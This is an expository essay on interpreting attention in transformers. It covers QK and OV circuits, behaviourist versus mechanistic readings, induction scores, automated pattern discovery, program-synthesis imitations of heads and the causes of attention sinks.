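# Behaviourist and Mechanistic Readings of Attention Geometry in Transformers

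## How attention works, and two ways of reading it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually of text, and uses an operation called attention to let each part of the sequence draw on other parts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as now the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. While a transformer runs, it produces tables of numbers that show how much each word draws on each other word. Anyone with access to the model's internals can print these tables.

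There are two ways to read such a table. A behaviourist reading describes regularities in the tables and in the model's outputs, without claiming what produces them. A mechanistic reading identifies the internal quantities and operations that produce a table, and predicts the effects of altering them. The term "behaviourist" comes from psychology, but here it refers to a kind of account rather than a school. Most researchers combine the two readings.

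### From tokens to an attention pattern

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream had 512 dimensions in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it holds the token's first vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

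The attention part consists of several attention heads running side by side, eight per layer in the original model. A head sets, for each token, which other tokens to take information from, and copies over a transformed version of that information. To do so it multiplies the residual vector x at each position by three matrices of learned weights:

q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

These are the query, the key and the value. They are much shorter than x, with 64 dimensions each in the original model. The head takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, and the result (the attention score) is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. With all the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q and all the keys as the rows of K, the attention pattern is

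A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where d is the number of dimensions in a query. Softmax works on one row at a time. It exponentiates each score and divides by the row's total, so that every weight is positive and each row sums to 1. In models that write text from left to right, the head first sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

Dividing by √d keeps the spread of the scores from growing with d. If the components of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. For d = 64, the scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training would then stall because the gradients become extremely small. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

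Once it has the weights, the head mixes the values and maps the mixture back to the size of the residual stream with a fourth matrix, W_O. Its output at the query's position is

W_O Σ A_qk v_k

with the sum running over the tokens k. The original paper joins the results of all heads end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this equals running each head by itself and adding up the outputs. The algebra is trivial, but it is what makes a single head a sensible thing to study or to remove.

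It also helps to write the score without mentioning queries and keys at all. Substituting their definitions gives

q · k = (W_Q x_q)ᵀ(W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k,  where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The attention score is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of the two residual vectors when the other is held fixed. A single matrix, W_QK, therefore determines the head's score for any pair of residual vectors. This matrix is large but has low rank. If the residual stream has 512 dimensions and the queries have 64, at least 448 independent directions in the residual stream have no effect on the query, so information stored along them cannot affect where that query attends.

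### A head worked by hand

Take a head with two-dimensional vectors, and leave out the division by √d to keep the arithmetic simple. One token has the query (2,0). It can draw on two tokens, whose keys are (1,0) and (0,1). The scores are

(2,0) · (1,0) = 2  and  (2,0) · (0,1) = 0

Exponentiating gives e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, which add to 8.39. The weights are therefore 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88 and 1/8.39 ≈ 0.12. A picture of the attention pattern would show only a dark square for one token and a pale one for the other.

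Now give the first token the value (0,3) and the second the value (4,0). The mixture is

0.88 × (0,3) + 0.12 × (4,0) ≈ (0.48, 2.64)

and W_O carries it into the residual stream. Suppose the second token's value were ten times as long, (40,0). The weights would stay at 0.88 and 0.12, while the mixture would become about (4.8, 2.64). The token with an eighth of the attention would then supply most of what the head writes.

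The same head can illustrate what W_QK does. Let the residual vectors be two-dimensional too, let each token's key equal its residual vector, and let the query token's residual vector be (0,1). A matrix W_Q that turns (0,1) into (2,0) needs only one nonzero entry, a 2 in the top right. The only nonzero entry of W_QK is then a 2 in the bottom left, and x_qᵀ W_QK x_k is 2 for the first token and 0 for the second, as before.

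The query token and the second token have the same residual vector, (0,1), but the score between them is zero, so attention does not measure how similar two tokens are. The score also depends on which vector is the query and which is the key. With (1,0) on the query side and (0,1) on the key side, it drops from 2 to 0. The weights don't determine the vectors that produced them either, since a first key of (1,7) would have given the same row of weights.

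### Two circuits in one head

Elhage and colleagues split a head into two circuits, as in the example above. The QK circuit consists of the query and key weights and determines where the head attends. The OV circuit consists of the value and output weights, multiplied together as W_O W_V, and determines what the head writes once it attends. To show that the two can be treated separately, they imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. In a transformer with attention layers but no MLPs, the model's output scores for the next token (its logits) are then a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in the patterns.

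In a one-layer model of this kind, a researcher can work out the model's behaviour from its weights without running it on any text. Multiplying the QK and OV circuits by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back produces two tables. The QK table gives the attention score for every pair of a current token and an earlier token. The OV table gives how much attending to each earlier token shifts the prediction of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the OV table has about 2.5 billion entries.

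Tables of this size are too large for anyone to hold in mind as an explanation, but they yield predictions that an attention map would not suggest. Suppose that a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Where the head attends depends on both "keep" and the current word, "in" or "at", but what it writes depends only on "keep". It must therefore also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found that such errors were common in their one-layer models. The attention pattern would not reveal them, because it would show only that "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", which looks sensible.

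"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also uses the eigenvalues of the expanded OV matrix to summarise an OV circuit. If a head copies, attending to a token should make that same token more likely, and the eigenvalues should be mostly positive. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. The paper treats this as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some of the tokens it reads.

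These are toy models. They have no MLPs, which the authors consider a major weakness of the work, and they omit biases and layer normalisation, which rescales the residual vector before each layer reads it. From the second layer on, queries and keys also depend on what earlier heads have written, so predicting which words will attend to which requires knowing what is in the residual stream as well as W_QK.

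Production models also depart from the plain formula. Many add bias terms or rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The score is then no longer simply x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, but *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* shows how to keep one fixed matrix per head by transforming the token vectors first. Barez and colleagues list other variants, including grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values (used in Llama 3), and DeepSeek-V3's multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values. Where a head attends can still be separated from what it writes in these designs, though the matrices need more careful handling.

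### Three things called attention geometry

Researchers use the phrase "attention geometry", and talk of geometry in transformers generally, for at least three different objects.

*Attention Geometry* (Candanedo, 2026) studies the pattern matrix. Because each row sums to 1, one can treat the weights as the probabilities of a random walk from token to token, and ask what kind of space the walk explores. Where a head links only near neighbours, the walk resembles heat spreading over a curved surface. But attention also links distant points, and Candanedo argues that the ordinary geometry of surfaces no longer applies there and that one needs a more general calculus built on the walk itself.

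In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) use "attention geometry" to mean the arrangement of queries and keys. They study its spectrum, roughly how far the vectors spread out along different directions. They report that when keys shrink, the spectrum of QKᵀ narrows and the attention weights become more peaked. To test whether this was a coincidence, they controlled the keys' spectrum during training, over five random seeds. Forcing it to shrink made attention sharper, and holding it at its initial spread made attention softer. The trend did not hold in every family of pretrained models they checked, and over one full pretraining run it appeared early and later faded.

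A third group of results concerns the residual stream. In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) took vectors from intermediate layers of six language models and measured how close each one was to its own final state and to final states from other contexts. Early on, a vector is already closer to its own final state than to the average final state from another context, but many individual final states from other contexts are closer still. The measurement does not involve any particular head, but it is relevant to attention because queries and keys are computed from residual vectors.

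Nobody can picture these vectors in an ordinary model, where they have 64 or even thousands of dimensions. To avoid this problem, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer, one head and only two dimensions throughout. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. Whenever a plus sign appears, the next token must be the most recent even number. After 20,000 training steps, which took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop, the model's error on this rule had fallen from about 90% to nearly zero.

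Twelve tokens and eight positions give 96 possible input vectors, few enough to show on one plot. The even numbers are spread out at the top, the odd numbers cluster in the middle, and the plus sign is far from both. The vectors for the eight positions line up in order. After multiplication by W_Q and W_K, the plus sign's queries form a narrow line, and the keys of the even numbers lie closer to it than those of the odd numbers. The attention pattern follows from this layout. A plus sign attends to even numbers, and the arrangement of the position vectors favours the latest position. Attention scores depend on the dot product rather than distance, so a distant key in the right direction can score higher than a near one. Mahajne and Moldwin conclude that the learned geometry implies an algorithm, which one can read off the plane step by step.

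A behaviourist reading uses the pattern matrix and the model's inputs and outputs. It could be used to find, for example, that plus signs attend to the last even number. A mechanistic reading uses the residual vectors, the weights that map them to queries and keys, and the queries and keys themselves. Using "attention pattern" for the matrix and "attention geometry" for the vectors reduces confusion, although Candanedo does not follow this convention.

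A finding about vectors, such as that keys cluster or that residual vectors drift towards their endpoints, describes a regularity, just as a finding about patterns does. It becomes part of a mechanistic reading only when someone states what the arrangement of the vectors does in the computation and what would happen if it were different. Gupta and colleagues did this for the spread of the keys when they forced it to change. The comparison of residual vectors with their endpoints is only descriptive.

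### Behaviourism and the cognitive turn

Behaviourism was the programme of restricting psychology to the study of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes three things: a rule about method (psychology should not concern itself with mental states), a research programme that explains behaviour by stimuli, responses and histories of reinforcement, and a thesis about what mental words mean. John Watson championed the rule about method, and B. F. Skinner combined all three. Miller (2003), in *The cognitive revolution*, recalls from his own training how American experimental psychologists recast perception as discrimination and memory as learning because mental events are not publicly observable. By the mid-1950s he and others had concluded that the programme could not succeed. Noam Chomsky remarked that calling psychology the science of behaviour was like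 calling physics the science of reading meters, and in 1959 he argued that reinforcement could not explain how small children produce sentences they have never heard. The deeper objection was that people's behaviour depends on how they represent their surroundings, not just on what those surroundings have been. Cognitive science took internal representation and processing as its subject. Miller dates its conception to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at MIT.

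Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks is ready for its own cognitive revolution. They write that most deep learning research rests on the behaviourist assumption that studying what models do is enough to understand their capabilities and risks. They classify methods that explain a given output after the fact as behaviourist. These include feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input mattered, and counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in the input that would have changed the output. They contrast these methods with mechanistic interpretability. They divide it into semantic interpretation, the study of what a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations.

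Their use of David Marr's levels of analysis shows why access to a network's numbers is not enough. Marr, a neuroscientist, distinguished the goal of an information-processing system, the representations and algorithm it uses to reach that goal, and the physical or software medium that implements them. For a trained network, one can always describe the middle level by saying that the representations are the vectors and the algorithm is the sequence of matrix multiplications. But this is true of every transformer, so it doesn't explain how any of them works. An informative description requires interpretation, such as the claim that a certain direction among the keys represents even numbers.

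Davies and Khakzar call mechanistic interpretation and behavioural explanation complementary. They give the example of class activation mapping, which uses activations inside an image classifier to show which parts of a picture led to its answer. Barez and colleagues agree, saying that behavioural tests help to validate mechanistic findings and that odd behaviour gives researchers a reason to look inside the model.

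The historical analogy is loose in one respect, because a researcher with a model's weights can read every number in it, whereas Watson's colleagues could not observe their subjects' inner states and made a principle of leaving them out. A researcher who chooses to describe only the attention patterns usually does so for convenience or to save resources, and need not hold any doctrine about what lies behind them.

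### A head's pattern as its behaviour

Davies and Khakzar apply "behaviorist" to explanations of a model's outputs. An attention pattern is not an output, so calling a description of patterns behaviourist extends their term. It treats the head as the thing under study and the pattern as the head's behaviour.

Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the study of input–output pairs with the model as a black box, and mechanistic interpretability as the study of internal computations, including activations. Under these definitions, examining an attention map is not behavioural. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) instead class attention visualisation as observational, along with other post hoc explanations. They reserve "mechanistic" for work that establishes causes by intervention, such as ablation, which removes a head's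 contribution and measures the effect. They add that the categories overlap, and that the same visualisation can be purely observational in one study and part of a mechanistic analysis in another.

Treating attention patterns as behaviour has precedents. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, remarked that many heads "exhibit behavior related to the syntactic and semantic structure of the sentences". Skinner had no objection to inner events, provided they were described in the same terms as outward behaviour. The strongest reason for treating attention patterns this way is that it puts the boundary between behaviour and mechanism where the kind of evidence changes. A catalogue of attention patterns, like a catalogue of outputs, records what happened over some set of inputs but does not establish what caused it.

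The attention pattern is the result of a head's computation, but it is also a working part of the model, because the head multiplies the values by it and everything downstream depends on the product. A researcher can record the matrix A as behaviour and later overwrite it as an intervention, so "behaviourist" and "mechanistic" describe accounts of the matrix rather than the matrix itself.

In the model trained on plus signs, the plus signs attend to even numbers, and the keys of the even numbers cluster near the plus sign's queries. We could intervene by moving the key of 7 into that cluster and checking whether the model starts to answer 7. If it did, all three results would be consistent with the model representing evenness, but also with it having only sorted its vocabulary into permitted and forbidden answers, because the even numbers are exactly the tokens that may follow a plus sign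 in this task. Such rival descriptions are far harder to list for a language model with thousands of dimensions and hundreds of heads. What can we conclude about a model's internal representations from an attention pattern, a regularity in its geometry, or an intervention?

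## Describing and imitating attention patterns

Attention patterns are easy to record, since a single pass over a text gives the pattern of every head in the model. Recording them requires no theory of features, meaning an account of which directions among the model's vectors represent which properties of the input. Building such a theory takes long work on each model, because every model has its own dimensions and axes. An attention pattern over 256 tokens, however, is a 256 × 256 table in any model, and the tokens label its rows and columns.

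Besides the practical case for a behaviourist reading, there is a scientific one, because a good description may let researchers predict what a model will do even when nobody knows how the model does it.

### Catalogues of heads

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, an early survey, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words and whose heads can attend in both directions. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the base version, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and saved the attention patterns of all 144 heads. Four heads put an average of more than half their attention on the previous token, and five did the same for the next token. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that a single word typically received no more than a tenth of it.

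"What Does BERT Look At?" tested whether any of BERT's attention heads followed grammar by treating each head as a classifier that needs no further training. A head's prediction for each word was the other word that received the most weight. The paper scored these predictions against newspaper sentences with grammatical annotations. Although BERT was trained without grammatical labels, one head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy.

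The accuracies need to be compared with a simple baseline because grammatical partners often stand a fixed distance apart. Clark and colleagues therefore also scored the rule of always picking the word at the best fixed distance. That rule reached only 40.0% for direct objects and 51.7% for determiners. For nouns that modify other nouns, however, the best head scored 70.4% and the rule 70.2%, so a head that always attended to the next word would have done about as well. No single head did well across all relations. The best one got 34.5% right, against 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

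A small trained classifier that combined the patterns of all the heads with ordinary word vectors reached 77%. This shows that a classifier trained on labelled examples can recover much of a sentence's structure from the patterns, but it doesn't show that BERT uses that structure.

Catalogues of attention heads have grown, and *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists many named types in newer models. Some names only describe where a head attends, such as previous-token heads, rare-word heads, and duplicate heads, which attend to tokens that occur more than once. Others describe a function. A "memory head" retrieves knowledge stored in the weights, and a "negative head" favours the answer "no" to yes-or-no questions. Attention patterns alone can support the first kind of name, but the second needs further evidence. The survey groups all of these heads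 under four stages (recalling knowledge, identifying the context, reasoning, preparing an answer). The stages are an analogy borrowed from accounts of human problem-solving, not a finding about the models.

### The induction score

Clark and colleagues needed annotated sentences to know where a head ought to attend, but for induction heads, researchers can construct the right answer themselves. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, the head attends to B and makes B more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in two-layer models. A head in the first layer writes into each position which token came before it. The keys of the induction head in the second layer use this information, so a query from the later A matches the position after the earlier A.

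Tracing these weights becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens. They must show both prefix matching, which is attending to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and copying, which is raising the logit of the token attended to.

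The induction score measures prefix matching. In the version of Olsson and colleagues, the test text consists of a start-of-sequence token and then 25 random tokens, written out four times. The score is the average weight from each token to the token that directly followed the same token before. For a block of n tokens written out twice, this is

score = average of A(i, i − n + 1) over all positions i in the second copy

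because the same token stood n places earlier, and its successor one place after that. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses a version in which a head with the ideal pattern scores exactly 1. The tokens are random so that ordinary facts about English, such as that "of" often precedes "the", cannot help. The start token turned out to matter. Without it, some heads that did match prefixes in real text received anomalously low scores.

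The score separates heads clearly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 by chance. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and a few reach 0.98.

The induction score measures how a QK circuit behaves on exact repetitions. Copying depends on the OV circuit and needs a separate test, so Olsson and colleagues measured how much a head raises the logit of the attended token relative to the logits of other tokens. Heads that scored high on one test also tended to score high on the other. In small attention-only models, the induction score also correlated with a quantity computed from the weights alone, so in those models the behavioural test identifies the mechanism the heads are named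 after. In other models, the link between score and mechanism is weaker. The test can miss heads that match similar rather than identical tokens, and removing the top-scoring head had weak or non-significant effects in the GPT-2 family, according to *Reading Without a Reader*.

### Finding patterns nobody has named

Scores and grammatical tests detect only the patterns researchers thought to look for. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to pick out recurring patterns without a list of them. They treated each attention pattern as a greyscale picture and used a masked autoencoder, an image model that learns by restoring hidden parts of pictures. Their version, AP-MAE, divides a 256 × 256 pattern into squares 32 tokens wide, hides half of the squares and reconstructs those from the rest. Because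 a few tokens receive most of the weight in any head, Katzy and colleagues first took the logarithm of the weights. When they skipped this step, the reconstructed squares were corrupted.

The patterns came from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, as the models filled gaps in Java files. Training AP-MAE on 72 million patterns took under 100 GPU-hours. AP-MAE transfers fairly well between models. Its reconstruction loss was 0.0071 to 0.0076 on patterns from the model it was trained on, and 0.0076 to 0.0101 on patterns from the other two sizes.

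AP-MAE also condenses each pattern into 512 numbers. Katzy and colleagues grouped these condensed patterns separately for each head, using about 110,000 inputs from ten code-completion tasks and a control with random tokens. Many groups looked familiar, with diagonals like those of induction heads or vertical stripes where one token receives attention from everywhere. Others showed nested square blocks that they had not seen described before. The squares disappeared on random tokens, so they suggested that squares mark heads doing meaningful computation. This is a guess based on a correlation, but it gives researchers a specific set of heads to examine.

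They then tested whether attention patterns could predict the model's mistakes. For each completion, they recorded which group every head's pattern fell into and trained a standard classifier to predict from this alone whether the completion was right. Half of the completions were right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier reached between 55% and 70%, depending on the task. It did best at predicting whether the 15-billion-parameter model would end a line correctly, but did little better than guessing on variable names and text strings.

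The classifier also ranked heads by how strongly their patterns pointed to a right or a wrong answer. Katzy and colleagues removed the highest-ranked heads and reran the models on 1,000 completions the models had got right and 1,000 they had got wrong. On line endings, removing a small number of heads gave the largest model a net gain of 271 right answers, or 13.6% of the 2,000. Half the answers in the sample started out wrong, which left a lot of room for such gains. Removing more heads, from about 100 to 400 depending on the model and task, made every right answer wrong.

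Removing heads from either end of the ranking could help, whether their patterns had pointed to a right answer or a wrong one. A head's pattern can therefore indicate a right answer even when the head doesn't help produce it. Katzy and colleagues suspect that removal settles a competition between redundant circuits, but they did not test this. They describe AP-MAE as a way to "identify patterns rather than provide explicit explanations" and recommend it for choosing which heads to study more closely.

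### Predicting behaviour without finding its cause

A stronger version of this argument holds that prediction is worthwhile even where the patterns cause nothing. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could reach perfect accuracy by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers but is not nested. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but on the new kind of string, different groups of models followed different rules.

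Li and colleagues tried to tell the groups apart using only attention patterns on familiar strings. They searched for heads whose attention weights at the last token, where the model makes its prediction, separated positions that break the nesting rule from all others. A position breaks the rule if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the rule.

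The researchers then forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on the new strings fell in models whose heads always favoured the rule-breaking positions, as one would expect if the heads carried out the rule. But accuracy rose in models with a more common type of head, which favoured the rule-breaking positions only when the whole string ended in violation and favoured the other positions when it did not. The patterns of these more common heads predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though they made it follow the rule less well.

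Li and colleagues defend this use of patterns as instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that theories need only predict observations. They compare it to genetics, where researchers have linked inherited red hair to painkiller tolerance by correlation. Finding such correlations requires a population of models, but nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large language model to find out which head types go with which behaviour. The method also requires each head's label to stay the same across inputs, but a quarter of the heads of the more common type switched to favouring the rule-breaking positions on the new strings.

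### Programs that imitate a head

A catalogue label such as "previous-token head" is vague about exceptions. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced such labels with Python programs that take a sentence and return a full attention pattern. Each program makes a definite prediction for every pair of tokens, and its output can replace the head's own pattern in the model.

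Hayes and colleagues worked with BERT, GPT-2 small (144 heads), TinyLlama-1.1B (704 heads) and Llama-3B (672 heads). They recorded each head's patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and summarised the strongest 2.5% of the weights in a prompt for the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Claude wrote a Python function to reproduce the pattern, with access to standard language tools such as a grammatical parser. The researchers ran the function, showed Claude the sentences on which the function had done best and worst, and let Claude revise it once. They kept whichever version did better on held-out sentences. This produced 1,664 programs, one per head, for about $150.

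To compare a program's pattern Â with the real pattern A, they used intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

with both sums running over all pairs of tokens. A perfect copy scores 1, and a pattern that shares no weight with the original scores 0. Take a row with the weights 0.88 and 0.12, as in the head worked by hand earlier, and a program that puts everything on the first token. The smaller values add up to 0.88 and the larger ones to 1.12, so the score is 0.79. Spreading the weight evenly would score 0.62/1.38 ≈ 0.45.

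Because every row sums to 1, a program that puts a share t of the weight in the wrong place, averaged over rows, has IoU = (1 − t)/(1 + t). A score of 0.69 therefore means that about 18% of the weight is in the wrong place, and a score of 0.79 means about 12%.

Hayes and colleagues then chose the highest-scoring program for each head from all the programs written for that model. These best programs had a mean score of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, well above the scores of random and uniform patterns. An appendix gives lower means of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The programs fit most of BERT's heads poorly, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to BERT's attending in both directions. In every model, a substantial fraction of heads had no program that scored 60% or more.

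Next they replaced the heads' patterns with those of the programs, starting with the best-fitting heads, and measured perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between. With 25% of heads replaced, they report that perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average across the three left-to-right models. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, models kept their accuracy with up to 30–40% of heads replaced.

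Hayes and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been changed. In the second, they set each head's output to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this did less damage than the wrong programs but more than the right ones at every level tested. In TinyLlama, zeroing heads did as much damage as replacing their patterns until about a quarter of the heads had been changed.

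### What a successful replacement shows

The programs that Hayes and colleagues use supply only a head's attention pattern, so they replace only the QK circuit. The original OV circuit still determines what the head writes. The toy head that wrongly promotes "bay" after "keep … in" would still do so with a perfect program for its pattern, because the OV circuit causes that mistake. The experiment supports the claim that a short rule about the text can stand in for the computation of where to attend. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the method "can almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads.

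The program may also produce the pattern quite differently from the head. It takes the sentence as input and can call a parser, whereas the head computes dot products between vectors that earlier layers have written. If a program that finds the verb of each direct object closely matches a head's pattern, it gives us a good description of that pattern on the sentences tested. The match doesn't show which directions in the residual stream carry the information, or whether the head would still attend to the verb if it were in an unusual position.

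For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. With the programs written for them, heads had mean scores of only 0.46 in GPT-2 and 0.28 in TinyLlama. The method's success thus comes largely from general-purpose programs that fit many heads at once, which suggests that the heads' patterns vary less than their number would imply. This also weakens the case that Claude studied each head's pattern and worked out what that head does.

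The damage done by wrong programs in the controls shows that a head's pattern matters, at least in that a bad one can ruin the model. It doesn't show that the head was useful, because a wrong program makes the OV circuit write real content from the wrong tokens, and that may be worse than writing nothing. The categories also overlapped more than Hayes and colleagues had intended. By their own check, the average patterns of different categories were too similar to count as separate classes.

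Deleting heads is the fairer comparison. For GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs consistently gave better perplexity than deleting them, so the programs preserve something that the model uses. The benchmark results are weaker evidence. Deletion and replacement gave almost the same accuracy until about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were affected, and with 200 questions per benchmark, a difference of a few points would be hard to detect anyway. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first TinyLlama heads to be replaced or deleted were mostly attention sinks, which put nearly all their weight on one token and take little information from it. That would explain why their patterns were easy to imitate and why deleting them did little harm.

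### Why attention collects on one token

Clark and colleagues had found the same phenomenon in BERT. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. This token occurs twice in a passage of up to 128 tokens, so an even spread would have given the two occurrences together about 1/64. They proposed that heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply. For example, the head that links direct objects to verbs mostly attends to the separator from words that are not nouns. Gradients also indicated that changing the weight on the separator would have very little effect on BERT's predictions. The separator did not seem to gather information about the whole passage for other heads to read, because at the separator itself, heads put over 90% of their weight on the two separators.

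In models that write from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention must form a sink to solve some tasks. Softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1, so a head must always attend to something. In Ran-Milo's task, the model must output the average of the tokens so far at the one position that carries a trigger, and zero everywhere else. The average excludes the first token, which has no content.

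If a one-layer model puts a noticeable share of its attention on an ordinary token at a position without the trigger, its OV circuit must map that token to almost nothing, because the output there has to be close to zero. Since the contents of tokens are random, the same holds for a whole range of possible tokens. But at the trigger, the model has to output the average of such tokens, which it cannot do if its OV circuit maps them to almost nothing. At positions without the trigger, the attention must therefore go to the first token, which the OV circuit can map to zero without losing anything. For any ε above zero, a one-layer model with small enough error puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the first token at every position without the trigger, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink in only one layer and at one such position.

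Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task perfectly without a sink, using ReLU attention, which turns negative scores into zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. As predicted, trained models developed strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU. The task is artificial, but heads in real models can behave similarly. Ran-Milo points to a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and to one in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

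This explains why a sink is useful but not how a given model builds one. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces that model's sink to its query bias, first-layer MLP and key weights. GPT-2 adds a learned bias b to every query, so the attention score contains the term b · W_K x_k. This term depends only on the attended token, so it raises or lowers that token's score by the same amount for every query. At the first position, the first layer's MLP turns the position vector into one with huge values in a few coordinates. The key weights map those coordinates onto the direction of b, which makes the term large only for the first token.

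They tested this by changing one part at a time on 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code. The table gives the average weight on the first position in layers 4 to 11, measured from tokens in the second half of each sample.

| Change to the model | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.25 |
| Use position 2's vector at position 1 | 0.02 |
| Erase the first token's word vector | 0.56 |
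| Zero the key weights for the three largest coordinates | 0.37 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.56 |

The sink therefore depends on the position, not on the word in it. But models without query biases and models without position vectors also have sinks, so the same pattern must arise in other ways in those models. An attention map would show the same dark first column for all of them.

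In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that early layers of Llama models give the first token enormous values in a few coordinates, almost regardless of which word it is. Normalisation then rescales the vector so that the other coordinates are close to zero, which gives the first token nearly the same key in every text. A head has a sink when the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other tokens. When Sun and colleagues trained models with larger heads, which have more room to separate the first token's key from the others, the measured share of sinks rose from 4% with 8 dimensions per head to 46% with 128. Sinks do not depend on the enormous values, however, since a different normalisation nearly eliminated those values and the share of sinks rose to 61%.

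Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, likewise trace the sink to two early blocks of the network and to the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. Researchers still disagree about whether sinks are idle. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, reviews work that treats the sink as a way of doing nothing and work that finds global information in it. The attention pattern cannot settle this disagreement because it shows how much weight the token receives but not what the token supplies.

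### Weighting attention by the value vector

If we ignore biases, token k adds α_k f(x_k) to a head's output, where α_k is its attention weight and f(x_k) = W_O W_V x_k. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed plotting the length of α_k f(x_k) instead of α_k, which adds part of the information missing from the attention map.

On BERT, this produced a different map from one of raw weights, which would suggest that the separator is the most important token in the middle layers. The separator, commas, full stops and the token that opens a passage all had large weights, but their contributions were mostly small because the tokens with the most weight had short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06, or almost none, for ordinary tokens. This supports the view of Clark and colleagues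 that attention to the separator serves as a no-op for BERT's heads.

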